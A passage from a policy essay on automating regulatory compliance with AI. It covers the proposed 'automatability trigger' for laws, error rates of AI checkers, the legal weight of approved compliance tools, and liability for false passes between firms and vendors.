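Regulators that can obtain reports from many companies can also look for the kind of pattern that DeepDelver found, without waiting for a leak. California will collect signed certifications for yearly cybersecurity audits, but its privacy agency would need the audit reports themselves to find copied ones. Because SOC 2 is voluntary, a regulator is less likely to have a full set of its reports. A central collection would also attract hackers, and an agency with a small staff might never look at most of it.

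### Rules that wait for automation

If automated checks become reliable, lawmakers could build them into the law. O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a regulation into force only once AI can cheaply automate compliance with it. They disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they present the trigger as a trade in which supporters of regulation accept a delay and opponents commit in advance to the law. Nobody knows how quickly AI will improve, so a fixed starting date, though simpler, could be too early or too late.

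Their example is an imaginary law restricting the export of AI models with certain risky capabilities. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed that met four conditions:

- It can determine whether the law covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of the models that the law doesn't cover, and misses no more than 1 percent of those it does.
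- Every affected firm can use it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily understand and review.

The figures are placeholders, but they help show what such a law would need. In this example, missing a covered model counts as a false pass. A 1 percent limit is much lower than most error rates researchers have measured for AI judges, and it is hard to verify. A system that made no mistakes on 300 covered models would meet the limit with 95 percent confidence. If only 20 existed, a perfect score would show only that the system probably misses fewer than about 14 percent. The trigger would be easiest to use for rules with thousands of known violations to test on, and hardest for rules about new and rare dangers.

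Even a low error rate can also produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose the law covers 20 of 1,000 models, and the system misclassifies 1 percent of the models the law covers and 1 percent of those it doesn't. It will flag about 30 models, and about 10 of those flags will be wrong. So the human review in the fourth condition would matter a lot to a small developer whose harmless model the system had flagged.

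The example also automates an unusually convenient part of compliance, because a firm that knows it may not export a model mostly just has to refrain from exporting it. Under California's opt-out right, even if an AI could determine which businesses the law covers, those businesses would still have to handle the forms, meet the deadlines and notify third parties. A trigger for that law would need error limits for each of those requirements, or at least for the combined verdict.

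Someone also has to certify that the automation is good enough. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that nothing in their sample text forces the Secretary to make a decision, so an administration hostile to regulation could delay the law for years. An administration that wanted the law might instead accept a vendor's flattering test results. The firms best placed to build the checking system may also be the AI companies that the law would regulate, and they could postpone the law by not building the system.

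Lawmakers could reduce these problems by setting a deadline for the decision and a final date on which the law takes effect regardless. They could also have a body with no stake in the result run the tests and keep its test cases secret. To encourage someone to build the system, O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments or philanthropists create datasets for it or promise to buy a working version.

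Risks may also appear before the tools for checking them. O'Keefe and Frazier argue that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least for risks that grow with general ability, but they accept that there may be exceptions. Software security looks like one, since AI was already finding thousands of serious faults while automated checks still passed many bad patches. A security law designed to take effect only once automated checks were nearly perfect would not have been in force then.

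### An approved check as evidence

O'Keefe and Frazier also propose rewarding firms that properly use an AI system that can automate compliance. Regulators might inspect these firms less often, or treat use of the system as "rebuttable evidence" that they comply, meaning that other evidence can still show a violation.

Suppose a shop runs an approved checker every day, and it passes the opt-out form for 40 days while the shop goes on selling the data of people who opted out. One of those people later proves it. The outcome depends on how much legal weight the pass has:

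| Weight of the pass | What happens to the shop | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is liable, though the regulator may take its efforts into account | It has less reason to pay for a good checker |
| Rebuttable evidence | It is liable, because the proof of sales outweighs the pass | It benefits from the checker until someone finds contrary evidence |
| Complete defence | It is not liable | It has little reason to look for faults that the checker misses |

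Rebuttable evidence seems the best of these, but it works only if someone can obtain the contrary evidence. A customer can't see the shop's database or the list it sends to partners. If the pass makes it harder for a regulator to open an investigation, no one may ever discover the violation. A firm that wants credit for using an approved checker should therefore have to keep the full record and hand it over on request.

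A firm should also have to show that the checker worked on the firm's own system, which Todd Snyder failed to do with its opt-out tool. The firm could do this by planting faults from time to time and keeping a record of whether the checker caught them.

Fewer inspections would be a more dangerous reward, because inspections are one of the few ways to discover false passes. If an approved checker passes 2,000 firms and 5 percent of those passes are wrong, 100 firms are breaking the rules without knowing it. Inspecting 200 firms at random would find about ten of them, while inspecting 20 would find about one. A regulator could safely require less routine paperwork from these firms, but it should keep enough random inspections to notice if the checker gets worse.

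Official approval also creates a new risk. If all 2,000 firms use the same checker and it misses forms that lose requests from people with apostrophes in their names, every firm with that fault gets a false pass. When firms use different checkers, at least one is more likely to catch the fault. The agency that approved the checker may also be reluctant to admit a mistake. Approval should expire when the vendor changes the underlying model, and a separate body should be able to challenge the approval.

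### Who pays for a false pass

Buying a compliance tool generally does not transfer a firm's legal duties to the vendor. Todd Snyder had to pay its fine even though a vendor provided the opt-out tool. In the Delve case, the companies that relied on flawed certifications may face legal and regulatory exposure, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). A SOC 2 report also doesn't replace duties under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

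There are good reasons to keep the firm liable. It chose the tool, controls the system, and can test whether the two work together, while the customer can do none of this. A firm that could escape liability by pointing to a vendor's certificate would also have reason to look for the most lenient vendor.

The strongest objection is that small firms can't evaluate an AI judge. Heavy penalties for a mistake that a shop with five employees had no way to detect might discourage it from using automated checks at all. It would be fairer to make the firm stop the violation and compensate the people affected in every case, but to reduce the penalty if it used a well-tested checker, investigated warnings and reported the fault promptly. A firm that ignored failed runs or tried different checkers until one passed its system should get no reduction.

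The vendor can also be liable. The FTC's settlement with accessiBe concerned what accessiBe had told its customers, and a regulator can bring such a case without excusing the customers' own violations. An auditor who signs a false statement may face professional discipline or a lawsuit from people who relied on the statement.

For most firms, though, the contract will determine how much they can recover from the vendor. DeepDelver reports that Delve's price for a package including SOC 2 fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations. If a $6,000 contract limited the vendor's liability to the fee, a customer that lost $500,000 because of a false pass would recover at most $6,000. Before signing, a buyer should ask who pays for losses from a false pass, whether the vendor has insurance for them, and who keeps the evidence if the vendor goes out of business.
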